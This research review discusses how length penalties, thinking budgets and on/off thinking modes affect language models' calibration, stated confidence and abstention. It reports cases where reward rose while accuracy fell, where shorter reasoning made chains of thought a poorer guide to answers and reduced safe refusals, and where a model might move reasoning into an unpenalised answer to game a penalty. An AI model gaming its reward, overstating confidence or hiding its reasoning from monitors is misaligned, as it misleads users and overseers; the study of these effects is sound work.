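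Other successors change the training signal. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. Its confidence target is a weighted average of the response's own result and its group's success rate. If 4 of 16 responses are right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 0.625 for a right response and 0.125 for a wrong one, instead of 1 and 0. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

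### Time or reward?

At step 8,200 of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek doubled the response limit to 65,536 tokens without changing the reward, and both accuracy and response length jumped. More room to think can therefore make a model more accurate under right-or-wrong grading. It won't necessarily make the model admit more doubt, and the fall in abstention after reasoning training suggests that it doesn't.

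Damani and colleagues ran each of their two trained models on HotpotQA with and without a written analysis of what might be wrong with the model's answer. Accuracy stayed between 61.7% and 63.0%.

| | Without analysis | With analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **Right-or-wrong reward** | 92 tokens, ECE 0.37 | 224 tokens, ECE 0.34 |
| **Confidence reward** | 113 tokens, ECE 0.09 | 249 tokens, ECE 0.03 |

The analysis lowered ECE by 0.03 under the ordinary reward and by 0.06 under the confidence reward. Changing the reward lowered it by about 0.3, with or without the analysis. A model trained to report its confidence accurately was much better calibrated with 113 tokens than a model trained with the ordinary reward was with 224. On the six other datasets, changing the reward lowered ECE by about 0.2, compared with 0.05–0.07 for the analysis.

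This case suggests that models overstate their confidence mainly because of the reward rather than haste. However, the comparison covers only a small range of response times, because the analysis added about 130 tokens and long reasoning can add thousands. Two of the four combinations also used a format that the model had not trained on.

Whether a model uses extra time can also depend on how honestly it assesses its own work. Shao and colleagues let their proof-writing model revise its work up to seven times, stopping early if it gave its own proof a perfect score. Proof quality rose substantially as they allowed more rounds. A model that always gave its first proof a perfect score would not have used any of the extra rounds.

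## Penalising long reasoning in training

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning gives a right answer the same reward whether it took 50 tokens or 2,000. A reasoning model may therefore write thousands of tokens about an easy problem. To cut computing costs, developers often continue the training with a reward that favours shorter responses. Studies of this further training are the closest existing test of training a model for speed. They come near the experiment that is missing for chat models, because they change the pressure on length while still grading answers as right or wrong. But because the models have already learned to reason at length, these studies show whether training for speed removes a habit of checking, not whether it stops the habit from forming.

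### Three ways to reward shorter reasoning

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three widely used methods:

- **ThinkPrune** sets a hard cap. The software cuts every training response off at a fixed number of tokens, then gives 1 point if what remains contains the right answer and 0 if it doesn't.
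- **L1** puts a target length in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", and varies it from example to example. The reward is 1 or 0 for the answer, minus α × |target − length|.
- **Kimi k1.5**, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, learned from a penalty relative to other samples. Each response gets a length score s = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest), where "shortest" and "longest" refer to the responses sampled for the same problem. A right answer earns 1 + βs. A wrong one earns βs if s is negative and 0 otherwise.

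The table applies the three rules to five invented responses to one problem, with a cap of 4,000 tokens, an L1 target of 3,000 tokens, α = 0.0001 and β = 1.

| Response | Hard cap | Length target | Relative penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Right, 3,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, 5,000 tokens | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

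Under the cap, a right answer that comes too late scores the same as a wrong one, but shortening a response that already fits earns nothing more. The L1 target penalises responses for being too short as well as too long, so the 1,000-token response would earn more if the model padded it. The relative penalty favours the shortest right answer in the group, even when all the responses are already short.

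### When a check pays for itself

A simpler penalty makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Let the reward be c − λT, where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, T is the number of tokens and λ is the price of a token. A model that is right with probability p earns p − λT on average. If a check of k tokens raises that probability to p′, the model earns p′ − λ(T + k) instead. The check pays if

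p′ − p > λk

With λ = 0.005, a 40-token check must raise the chance of success by more than 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

A check can raise that chance only when the first answer was wrong. If it fixes a share f of wrong answers and never spoils a right one, the gain is (1 − p)f. This gives the share of errors that a 40-token check has to fix to break even:

| Chance of being right before the check | Share of errors it must fix |
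|---|---|
| 0.3 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 100% |
| 0.9 | Cannot break even |

Once the model is right more than 80% of the time, even a perfect check of this length lowers the average reward, so training favours leaving the remaining errors uncorrected.

A check affects the reward differently under the other rules. Under a hard cap, it doesn't lower the reward unless it pushes the answer past the cap, which loses the whole point. Under L1, a useless check can raise the reward by bringing a short response closer to its target length. Under the relative penalty, a check of k tokens lowers a right answer's reward by about βk / (longest − shortest). If β = 1 and the responses range from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, a 40-token check lowers the reward by 0.01. If they range from 1,000 to 1,400, it lowers the reward by 0.1, so the penalty for checking grows if training makes the responses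 more alike in length.

With a fixed penalty per token and right-or-wrong grading, a check that can find an error but not fix it always lowers the reward. Under the confidence reward that Damani and colleagues used, such a check could raise it. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8² = 0.64 on average if the model states its confidence honestly. A perfect check would let the model state 100% or 0% instead, raising the average to 0.8 without changing the answer. That gain of 0.16 would offset the penalty for 32 tokens at λ = 0.005.

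### A reward that rose as accuracy fell

In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried the simple penalty with λ = 0.005. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, then trained it with reinforcement learning for 50 steps. On the GSM8K problems, its reasoning became shorter and its accuracy fell. The last column gives the average reward implied by these figures.

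| | Accuracy | Tokens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.147 |
| After 30 steps | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.175 |
| After 50 steps | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.209 |

Training produced the behaviour that the reward favoured. Xie and colleagues trained another version of the model to answer without any reasoning, and it got 21.2% of these problems right. The original reasoning therefore raised accuracy by about 33 percentage points, which added 0.33 to the reward, but the penalty for its 78 tokens was 0.39. With this penalty, the model would have received a higher reward by not reasoning at all.

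The result on MultiArith, a set of easier problems, does not fit this explanation. Accuracy there fell from 97.8% to 83.9% as length fell from 41.3 to 17.7 tokens, which lowered the average reward from 0.77 to 0.75. The model had shortened its reasoning too much even to maximise this reward, perhaps because it had learned to shorten its reasoning in the same way on every kind of problem.

This run was a baseline for a rival method, and λ = 0.005 is a large penalty, since the penalty for 200 tokens cancels the reward for a right answer. But Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model with a length penalty relative to other samples, total reward rose early in training while accuracy fell.

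### Waste first, then useful reasoning

Length penalties can also remove tokens that contribute nothing. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Compression Regularization*, tracked the correlation between length and correctness among responses to the same problem. At first the correlation was negative. Shorter responses were more often right, so the model could become briefer without losing accuracy. The correlation rose towards zero as training went on. A stronger penalty shortened responses faster but lowered accuracy more for the same reduction in length.

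Their results for Qwen3-8B include a useful control, reinforcement learning with no length penalty:

| | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | Average of seven mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.7%, 1,799 tokens | 64.4%, 12,611 tokens | 68.9%, 9,250 tokens |
| No length penalty | 96.1%, 1,018 tokens | 66.4%, 8,825 tokens | 70.6%, 5,998 tokens |
| Kimi-style penalty | 94.8%, 513 tokens | 54.6%, 6,282 tokens | 64.4%, 3,967 tokens |
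| Extra weight on the shortest right response | 96.1%, 713 tokens | 67.5%, 7,109 tokens | 71.7%, 5,133 tokens |

Training without a penalty already cut the average length by about a third and raised accuracy. Compared with that control, the Kimi-style penalty lowered accuracy by about one point on the easy GSM8K problems and 12 points on the AIME competition problems. The last row shows Wang and colleagues' own method, which reinforces the shortest correct response in each group and gives no reward for brevity alone. It made the model's responses shorter and slightly more accurate than the control's.

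Hard caps have a similar effect. When Liu and colleagues capped training responses at 8,192 tokens, average length over four benchmarks fell from 10,177 tokens to 2,915, while accuracy fell only from 56.9% to 55.3%. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, average accuracy fell to 49.4%, and AIME accuracy fell from 28.9% to 19.2%. More than 75% of responses to AIME problems exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% for the easier MATH problems, so the cap mostly cut off work on hard problems. Liu and colleagues then replaced the cap with a half-point bonus for correct answers within a target length, and set longer targets for harder problems. AIME accuracy rose to 34.2%, with 5,750 tokens per response instead of 15,956.

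Another way to protect hard problems is to charge only right answers for their length, with a reward of c × (1 − λT). A check then pays if

p′ − p > pλk / (1 − λ(T + k))

For λ = 0.005, 80 tokens of reasoning and a 40-token check, the right side is p/2. A model with a 10% chance of success needs the check to add 5 points, instead of 20 under the flat penalty, while one with a 50% chance needs 25. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* describes earlier work which found that applying the length penalty only to right answers can make training more stable. The cause is an open question, but the lower expected penalty for effort on hard problems may be part of it.

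*Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) penalises length only on problems that the model already solves reliably, and stops training once accuracy begins a sustained decline. It counts the tokens of the whole response, since a model could otherwise move its reasoning into an unpenalised final answer. In *ExpThink*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adjusted the length penalty to each problem's difficulty, and cut average length by up to 77% while improving accuracy. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) puts most of the penalty on the steps that contribute least to the right answer, and reports 64.3% shorter reasoning with 5.7% higher accuracy. Training can therefore shorten responses without reducing accuracy if it doesn't penalise every token equally.

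### Which checks disappear

Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-mini to label four kinds of behaviour in their model's responses to AIME problems, and tracked each one's share of the total during training. Backtracking fell from over 30% to just above 10%. The shares of verification and trying out cases stayed roughly the same, and the share of setting subgoals rose slightly.

These figures are shares, so the amount of verification can fall even if its share stays stable. In a run with the same settings, responses shrank to about a third of their original length. If the number of labelled behaviours fell in proportion to length, each response contained about a third as much verification as before and about a ninth as much backtracking. Accuracy in that run still rose from 28.9% to 31.5%, so much of the lost backtracking had probably done little good. When asked "1+1=?", the original model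 repeatedly reconsidered its answer, while a version trained with a similar reward simply answered.

Liu and colleagues measured how often seven words and phrases, including "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively", appeared per token of output. The rate fell as responses became shorter, then rose later in training while they stayed short. A raw count would have fallen simply because the responses were shorter. Adjusting for length also mattered in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), where counts of words such as "wait" and "maybe" separated Qwen3-8B's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.807 before the adjustment and 0.474, no better than chance, after it.

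In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning models waste many of their checks. They used GPT-5 to label the steps four open models took on four sets of mathematics problems. Steps in which a model commented on its own reasoning often made up a third or more of all steps. The share was highest on MATH problems, although the AIME problems were harder, so the models weren't reserving these steps for harder problems.

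Long and colleagues separated "rethinks", which change the approach, from "rechecks", which test an earlier result. For Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up 40–58% of these steps, and about 85–95% of rechecks only confirmed the earlier result.

Confirming checks can still be useful despite these counts, because it's impossible to tell in advance which check will find an error. If one recheck in ten corrects something, a response with ten of them fixes one error on average. Whether that is worth the extra tokens depends on the penalty per token, λ. If every correction changed a wrong final answer to a right one, each recheck would add 0.1 to the chance of success. A recheck would then be worth up to 20 tokens at λ = 0.005 and up to 200 at λ = 0.0005.

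Removing checks selectively gives better evidence of waste. When a model began a recheck, Long and colleagues' software looked up similar past rechecks. If those had rarely found errors, it inserted a short text telling the model to move on. This saved up to 20.3% of tokens at about the same accuracy, without further training. A flat length penalty uses no record of past rechecks, so it penalises a useful check as much as a redundant one. Nyandwi and colleagues also give a reason to look beyond the number of checks, because in their traces, well-calibrated confidence was one of the strongest signs of a right answer, unlike expressions of doubt.

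### Unanswerable questions after compression

Checking should sometimes reveal that a question has no answer. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy*, tested whether models recognise this when a passage doesn't contain the answer to a question about it. The table gives the share of these questions that each model correctly recognised as unanswerable, and the model's average output length. One version of L1 aims for the exact target length, and the other treats the target as a maximum.

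| | Original | L1, exact | L1, maximum | Told "Be concise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 51.0%, 1,125 tokens | 34.6%, 395 tokens | 36.6%, 409 tokens | 48.8%, 1,032 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.2%, 373 tokens | 56.4%, 362 tokens | 58.4%, 343 tokens | 60.4%, 355 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8%, 523 tokens | 79.0%, 373 tokens | 76.2%, 326 tokens | 73.4%, 518 tokens |

On the smallest model, L1 training cut output by almost two-thirds, and the model recognised far fewer unanswerable questions. On Qwen3-8B, it cut output by about 30–40%, and recognition improved slightly. Simply asking for brevity changed recognition by at most 2.4 points, but it hardly shortened the outputs, so this is weak evidence of how substantially shorter outputs would affect recognition.

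Thinkless uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to think at length. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way recognised 36.4% of the unanswerable questions, against 53.2% for the original model, although its average output grew from 487 tokens to 691. This suggests that the training itself can make a model worse at recognising such questions, even when its outputs don't get shorter. By contrast, a 32-billion-parameter model trained for shorter reasoning improved from 67.4% to 73.0% while its outputs shrank by about a quarter. Larger models may tolerate compression better, but the comparison covers only a few models, trained with different methods.

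Shorter reasoning could also help models abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets generally reduced abstention, and *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports such a benefit.

Under the simple reward c − λT, a model with no real chance of working out the answer loses less reward by briefly saying "I don't know" than by making a long failed attempt. But a brief guess loses no more than the abstention and might be right. The penalty therefore discourages long, futile searches, but it doesn't reward an honest "I don't know" more than a guess.

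A model that gets better at recognising unanswerable questions does not necessarily get better at declining for other reasons. After L1 training, Qwen3-8B gave safe responses to about 58–59% of harmful requests, down from 68.8%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that shorter reasoning may leave a model no room to reconsider a request, or that the new training may overwrite earlier safety training, but they did not test either explanation.

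### Confidence after training for brevity

No published study appears to have directly tested whether training for speed makes models overstate their confidence, by asking them how confident they are before and after length-penalised training. In their survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhu and Li (2025) name accuracy and the number of tokens as the field's two primary measures.

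A model could become overconfident if its accuracy fell while its stated confidence stayed the same. During Xie and colleagues' training run, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18 percentage points. If its average stated confidence had not changed, its confidence minus its accuracy would have grown by the same amount.

The closest evidence is about answer probability. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition mathematics problems with each of the three methods. They then tested the models on other kinds of task, mostly predicting an outcome from a description of a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes. For each question, they sampled ten answers and measured the share that matched the most common one.

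That share fell in 13 of 15 combinations of model, method and L1 target, by between 0.4 and 8.7 percentage points. It rose slightly in one and stayed the same in another. The drop in agreement suggests that training for speed didn't generally make models commit more firmly to one answer. But agreement alone doesn't show calibration, which also depends on how often the answers are right.

On the diabetes task, for example, the original Olmo model predicted diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half of samples for those in the prediabetic range and a quarter of samples for those with normal glucose. Its written reasoning still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but its predictions no longer reliably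 followed the patient's glucose level.

Across all the tasks, the chain of thought became a significantly poorer guide to the model's answers on similar questions in 11 of the 15 combinations. This decline tracked the loss of agreement much more closely than the reduction in length. On Qwen3-8B, the Kimi-style penalty shortened reasoning by 65%, yet agreement did not change and the reasoning became a slightly better guide. On a bank marketing task, L1 training raised Qwen3-4B's agreement from 74.7% to 83–85%.

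L1 also lets the user ask the same trained model for different lengths, so the effects of training and run-time budget can be compared. Longer targets did not restore the consistency that the models had lost in training. The trained Olmo model's self-agreement was 84.7%, 84.4% and 83.2% with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, compared with 91.9% before training. Self-agreement was also lowest at the longest target for the two Qwen models.

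## The same model with thinking switched on and off

Some reasoning models have a switch that turns long reasoning off. Researchers can then run the same weights with and without long reasoning, which fills both cells in one row of the two-by-two table.

### What the switch changes

Alibaba's Qwen3 models can run with thinking on or off, and *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how the switch works. The developers fine-tuned each flagship model, including Qwen3-32B, on a mixture of replies with and without long reasoning. Smaller models learned both modes from the flagships. With thinking on, the model reasons inside a marked block before it replies. With thinking off, the software inserts an empty block, and the model replies directly after it, as it was trained to do.

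The model was trained in both modes, which is an advantage over cutting short the reasoning of a model trained only to reason at length, as Podolak and Verma did. But the switch also changes which trained style the model uses, so a difference in confidence could come from the example replies for each mode as well as from the extra tokens.

Thinking off doesn't mean no reasoning, either. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) measured accuracy, length and the number of reflections per answer for the small Qwen3-4B:

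| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| **MATH** | 82.2%, 1,004 tokens, 0.12 reflections | 92.0%, 4,680 tokens, 19.6 reflections |
| **AIME 2024** | 20.7%, 4,636 tokens, 2.5 reflections | 61.7%, 11,596 tokens, 45.9 reflections |
| **GPQA Diamond** | 42.8%, 1,504 tokens, 0.08 reflections | 53.1%, 7,615 tokens, 67.0 reflections |

With thinking off, the model wrote about as much per AIME problem as it did per MATH problem with thinking on. But it reflected only about an eighth as often, even though AIME problems are harder, so length alone can't explain the difference. Not all the extra reflections were useful, though. A version modified to keep the two modes apart scored 94.8% on MATH with only 3.6 reflections per answer, although it used more tokens.

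### Ten levels of confidence

To test how thinking affects stated confidence, Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Two of these, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain short factual questions, where reasoning improves accuracy only a little. The other four are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, two difficult multiple-choice benchmarks.

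Every model received the same prompt, with three instructions:

1. Reason step by step to an answer.
2. Assess confidence in that answer by reviewing the reasoning so far.
3. Choose one of ten confidence classes, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0).

The non-reasoning models also reasoned step by step, so the study compares ordinary reasoning with what Yoon and colleagues call slow thinking, which involves exploring alternatives, verifying and backtracking. Three of the reasoning models rarely followed the instruction to assess their confidence, so the researchers inserted a sentence that made them begin. Giving the non-reasoning models a separate turn to assess their confidence did not close the gap with the reasoning models.

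Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset and had a lower AUROC in the other three. For the multiple-choice sets, this count uses only the Brier score and AUROC. Including the ECE figures from the preprint's appendix lowers the count to 32, because one reasoning model had an ECE of 0.105 on MMLU-Pro mathematics, against 0.094 for its counterpart.

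Qwen3-32B is the only model the study compares with itself, with thinking on and off. Its best-known result is that turning thinking on lowered ECE on TriviaQA from 0.207 to 0.063. In the preprint, however, all of Qwen3's main results with thinking on are identical to those of QwQ, a separate reasoning model, on all six datasets. One set was presumably copied from the other, so neither the 0.063 nor QwQ's figures can be relied on.

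Two further tests give separate figures for Qwen3. In one, the model saw only the verbal labels of the ten classes, and in the other it stated a probability directly.

| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| **TriviaQA, verbal labels** | Accuracy 71.7%, ECE 0.169, AUROC 0.67 | Accuracy 74.2%, ECE 0.079, AUROC 0.78 |
| **TriviaQA, direct probability** | Accuracy 70.7%, ECE 0.238, AUROC 0.74 | Accuracy 74.2%, ECE 0.169, AUROC 0.81 |
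| **NonambigQA, verbal labels** | Accuracy 51.0%, ECE 0.370, AUROC 0.60 | Accuracy 51.6%, ECE 0.246, AUROC 0.71 |
| **NonambigQA, direct probability** | Accuracy 50.9%, ECE 0.379, AUROC 0.66 | Accuracy 51.7%, ECE 0.380, AUROC 0.73 |

The third row is the most informative because accuracy hardly changed. Mean stated confidence, again estimated as accuracy plus ECE, fell from about 88% to 76%. By contrast, reasoning barely changed the Llama 3 model's stated confidence on school mathematics.

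In the last row, where Qwen3 stated a probability directly, thinking still helped it rank right answers above wrong ones but did not improve its ECE on NonambigQA. How much thinking reduces overconfidence therefore depends partly on how the researcher asks for the model's confidence.

### Alternatives in the chain of thought

To find out when the improvement happens, Yoon and colleagues cut each chain of thought at 10% intervals, from 0% to 100% of its length, and asked for an answer and a confidence class at each point. They used the factual questions because accuracy on them stays fairly stable when the reasoning stops early.

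The reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as their chain of thought went on. The non-reasoning models showed no consistent improvement, and their Brier scores on NonambigQA were best before any reasoning. Qwen3 only partly fits this pattern. In thinking mode, its AUROC on TriviaQA rose by about 0.005 with each tenth of the chain, but the fall in its ECE was not statistically significant.

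In one example, the question is which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. The model's answer is Cleisthenes throughout the chain of thought, but its confidence rises when a supporting fact appears, falls when Pericles comes up as an alternative, and rises again when he is ruled out.

The researchers then edited the chains of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 removed either the expressions of doubt, such as "maybe", or the alternatives and backtracking, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer. The model then answered again from the edited chain. These are the results on TriviaQA:

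| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chain | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.78 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.76 |
| Without expressions of doubt | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.84 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.73 |
| No chain of thought | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.69 |

Removing alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning made calibration error about as large as with no reasoning, but accuracy stayed the same. Explicitly assessing confidence contributed little by comparison. Expressions of doubt lowered the model's confidence overall but didn't help it tell right answers from wrong ones. Without them, the model almost always gave its confidence as 95% or 65%, and the answers it gave at 95% were generally right.

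A chain without its alternatives reads like a one-sided case for the answer, which any reader would find more convincing. The ablation therefore shows that stated confidence depends on the rival answers written in the chain, but not that considering them gave the model new knowledge about whether it was right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) supports this caution, finding that stated confidence follows how firmly a model has committed to an answer more closely than whether the answer is true. The pattern also held in four reasoning models, including the thinking version of Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model.

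When Yoon and colleagues appended "Wait," to finished reasoning chains to make models think further, calibration didn't necessarily improve. They suggest that the quality of the reasoning matters more than its quantity. Lacombe and colleagues found that calibration worsened as the thinking budget grew.

### Three examples of slow thinking

If slow thinking itself improves calibration, a model without reasoning training should benefit from it too. Yoon and colleagues tested this on three chat models without changing their weights. They put three examples of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's slow thinking in the prompt, taken from TriviaQA questions outside the test set.

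They report that ECE, the Brier score and AUROC improved for every model on both factual datasets. The largest gain on TriviaQA was for GLM-4, whose ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029. The 0.150 comes from a version of the test in which GLM-4 assessed its confidence in a second turn. When it answered and assessed its confidence in one turn, its ECE started at 0.084. The table gives ECE for both versions and for a reasoning model built on the same base.

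| | One turn | Two turns | With three examples | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TriviaQA** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.129 | 0.135 | 0.091 | 0.042 |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.084 | 0.150 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.096 | 0.104 |
| **NonambigQA** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.297 | 0.309 | 0.269 | 0.195 |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.246 | 0.338 | 0.126 | 0.209 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 0.302 | 0.326 | 0.279 | 0.288 |

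ECE was lower with the examples in every row, whichever starting figure is used. For GLM-4 and EXAONE, three examples improved calibration as much as reasoning training had, or slightly more. For Qwen2.5, they produced less than half the improvement that reasoning training had. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since ECE had a standard deviation of about 0.015 when Yoon and colleagues resampled the TriviaQA questions for two other comparisons.

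Accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points, so it doesn't explain the gains. AUROC rose in five of the six cases even against the one-turn results, and GLM-4's on TriviaQA went from 0.68 to 0.80. If the models had only copied a more modest tone from the examples and lowered every confidence by the same amount, AUROC would not have changed.

Three examples were enough to get these chat models to explore alternatives and lower their confidence accordingly, so chat training evidently had not removed that ability. This is the study's best evidence on whether training for quick answers removes an ability or leaves it unused. A developer might therefore be able to recover calibrated confidence from a chat model by changing the prompt, though the replies would be longer.

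The test can't show that chat training caused the disuse of slow thinking. To show that, the researchers would have needed to give the base models the same examples and see whether slow thinking came more easily before chat training than after. The published abstract also overstates the test by describing it as "fully isolating slow thinking", because the examples differed from the ordinary prompt in length, tone and displayed confidence as well as in the exploration of alternatives. Three equally long examples of straightforward reasoning would have been a useful control.

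Measurements inside a network also suggest that a model keeps its information about errors when thinking is off. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained classifiers on Qwen3-4B's internal activations to detect errors, and their AUROC differed by no more than 0.004 between the two modes. The model's accuracy differed much more, falling from 29.1% with thinking off to 12.8% with it on, even though the model generated about five times as many tokens. Results on standard mathematics problems are so different that something in the set-up may have put the thinking mode at a disadvantage. The classifier results still indicate that switching thinking on or off changes how the model uses its information about errors more than whether it has it.

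### Fewer errors, but more alike

The same switch can move answer probability and agreement between samples in a different direction from stated confidence. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in both modes on five benchmarks, with eight answers per question. It measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If n answers are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, that chance is

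C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose six of the eight answers are wrong, and of those, four are 12 and two are 15. Then C = (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or about 0.47.

| Qwen3-32B | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Thinking raised the figure in all ten comparisons of model and benchmark. This could be because thinking solves the easier problems and leaves only those with a tempting wrong answer, so the study also looked only at problems on which each mode made at least two errors. The figure still rose in nine comparisons, and the tenth had too few such problems.

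Sampling is less likely to expose such repeated errors, but thinking also makes errors rarer. On average, turning thinking on reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct, from 37% to 14%. Users who turn it on get fewer wrong answers, but agreement between samples is less helpful for spotting those that remain.

Qwen3-8B tended to give its right answers a higher probability than its wrong ones with thinking off, as is usual, but this reversed with thinking on. The probability then mostly reflects what the chain of thought has already concluded.

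Models that read images show a similar split. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning worsened the calibration of answer probability in most settings but improved the calibration of agreement between samples in all 16 comparisons. For one model on math questions with pictures, the ECE of answer probability rose from 0.047 to 0.200. The improvement in agreement doesn't conflict with the Qwen3 results, because ECE covers all answers and can improve when more of the agreed answers are right, even if samples also agree more on the remaining wrong answers.

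### Sounding less sure

Later work challenges the idea that reasoning training makes expressed confidence more honest. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared a model's wording with its internal confidence rather than with its accuracy. A second model scored how decisive each reasoning step sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated internal confidence for the same steps, for instance from token probabilities, and defined faithfulness as

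F = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

They applied this to two small chat models and to versions of them fine-tuned on long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. On SuperGPQA, the Llama model's median response grew from about 800 to 7,300 tokens. Its decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its internal confidence, by the token measure, rose slightly from 0.74 to 0.79. In the Qwen model, decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58 and the token measure only from 0.91 to 0.82. Faithfulness dropped in both models. The training had made them sound more hesitant without a matching drop in internal confidence.

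These results and those of Yoon and colleagues can both be true. If a model's internal confidence is too high, more cautious wording matches that confidence less well but matches the model's accuracy better. Gani and colleagues didn't report accuracy for this comparison, but QwQ, a much larger model, got only 47% of their SuperGPQA questions right, so 0.46 may suit the small Llama model better than 0.80 did. Gani and colleagues also scored the tone of the whole chain, whereas Yoon and colleagues scored one final statement of confidence. A model can reasonably hesitate while reasoning and still reach a firm conclusion.

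*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the earlier findings. It averaged results over instruction-tuned models and over reasoning models on short questions, including TriviaQA, and found only minor differences between the two groups. It attributes this to such questions needing little reasoning, but Yoon and colleagues found better calibration without better accuracy on these questions. The results may differ because group averages could hide a change within a matched pair of models, or because the two studies asked for confidence in different ways.

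*The Cognitive Penalty* (2026) found no benefit from turning thinking on in a small test of Qwen-3.5, a later model with 9 billion parameters. The model had to recognise manipulative proposals to an online organisation. When it succeeded, its average stated confidence was 0.954 with thinking off and 0.946 with thinking on. With thinking on, it was also fooled three times, at an average confidence of 0.950. Three failures are too few to establish much, but they show that thinking does not always lower confidence when the answer is wrong.

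Model size may account for some of the disagreement. Yoon and colleagues ran their main tests on models with about 32 billion parameters and found that the advantage of reasoning models grew with size. Even at that size, the reasoning models seldom chose a confidence below 55%, including on NonambigQA, where they got only about half the answers right. Zeng and colleagues report that reasoning models tend to state higher confidence when their reasoning is shorter. Brevity may make them overconfident, but models also write less about easy questions, where high confidence is justified.

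## Varying the thinking budget step by step

Researchers run one model on the same questions at many thinking budgets to see how its confidence changes as it thinks longer, which a thinking switch with only two settings can't show. Some of these sweeps suggest that longer thinking makes models overconfident, although Yoon and colleagues found that turning thinking on usually made them better calibrated. Much of the conflict arises because the studies define confidence differently, and some of the results are weaker than they look.

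### Guessing how confident experts are

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) labels many findings in its reports as "low", "medium", "high" or "very high" confidence. Lacombe and colleagues removed these labels from 300 statements and asked models to restore them. They scored the labels from 0 for "low" to 3 for "very high", and called a model overconfident if its average score was higher than the experts'. They did the same with 1,053 substances and other exposures that an international agency had classified by how strong the evidence is that they cause cancer.

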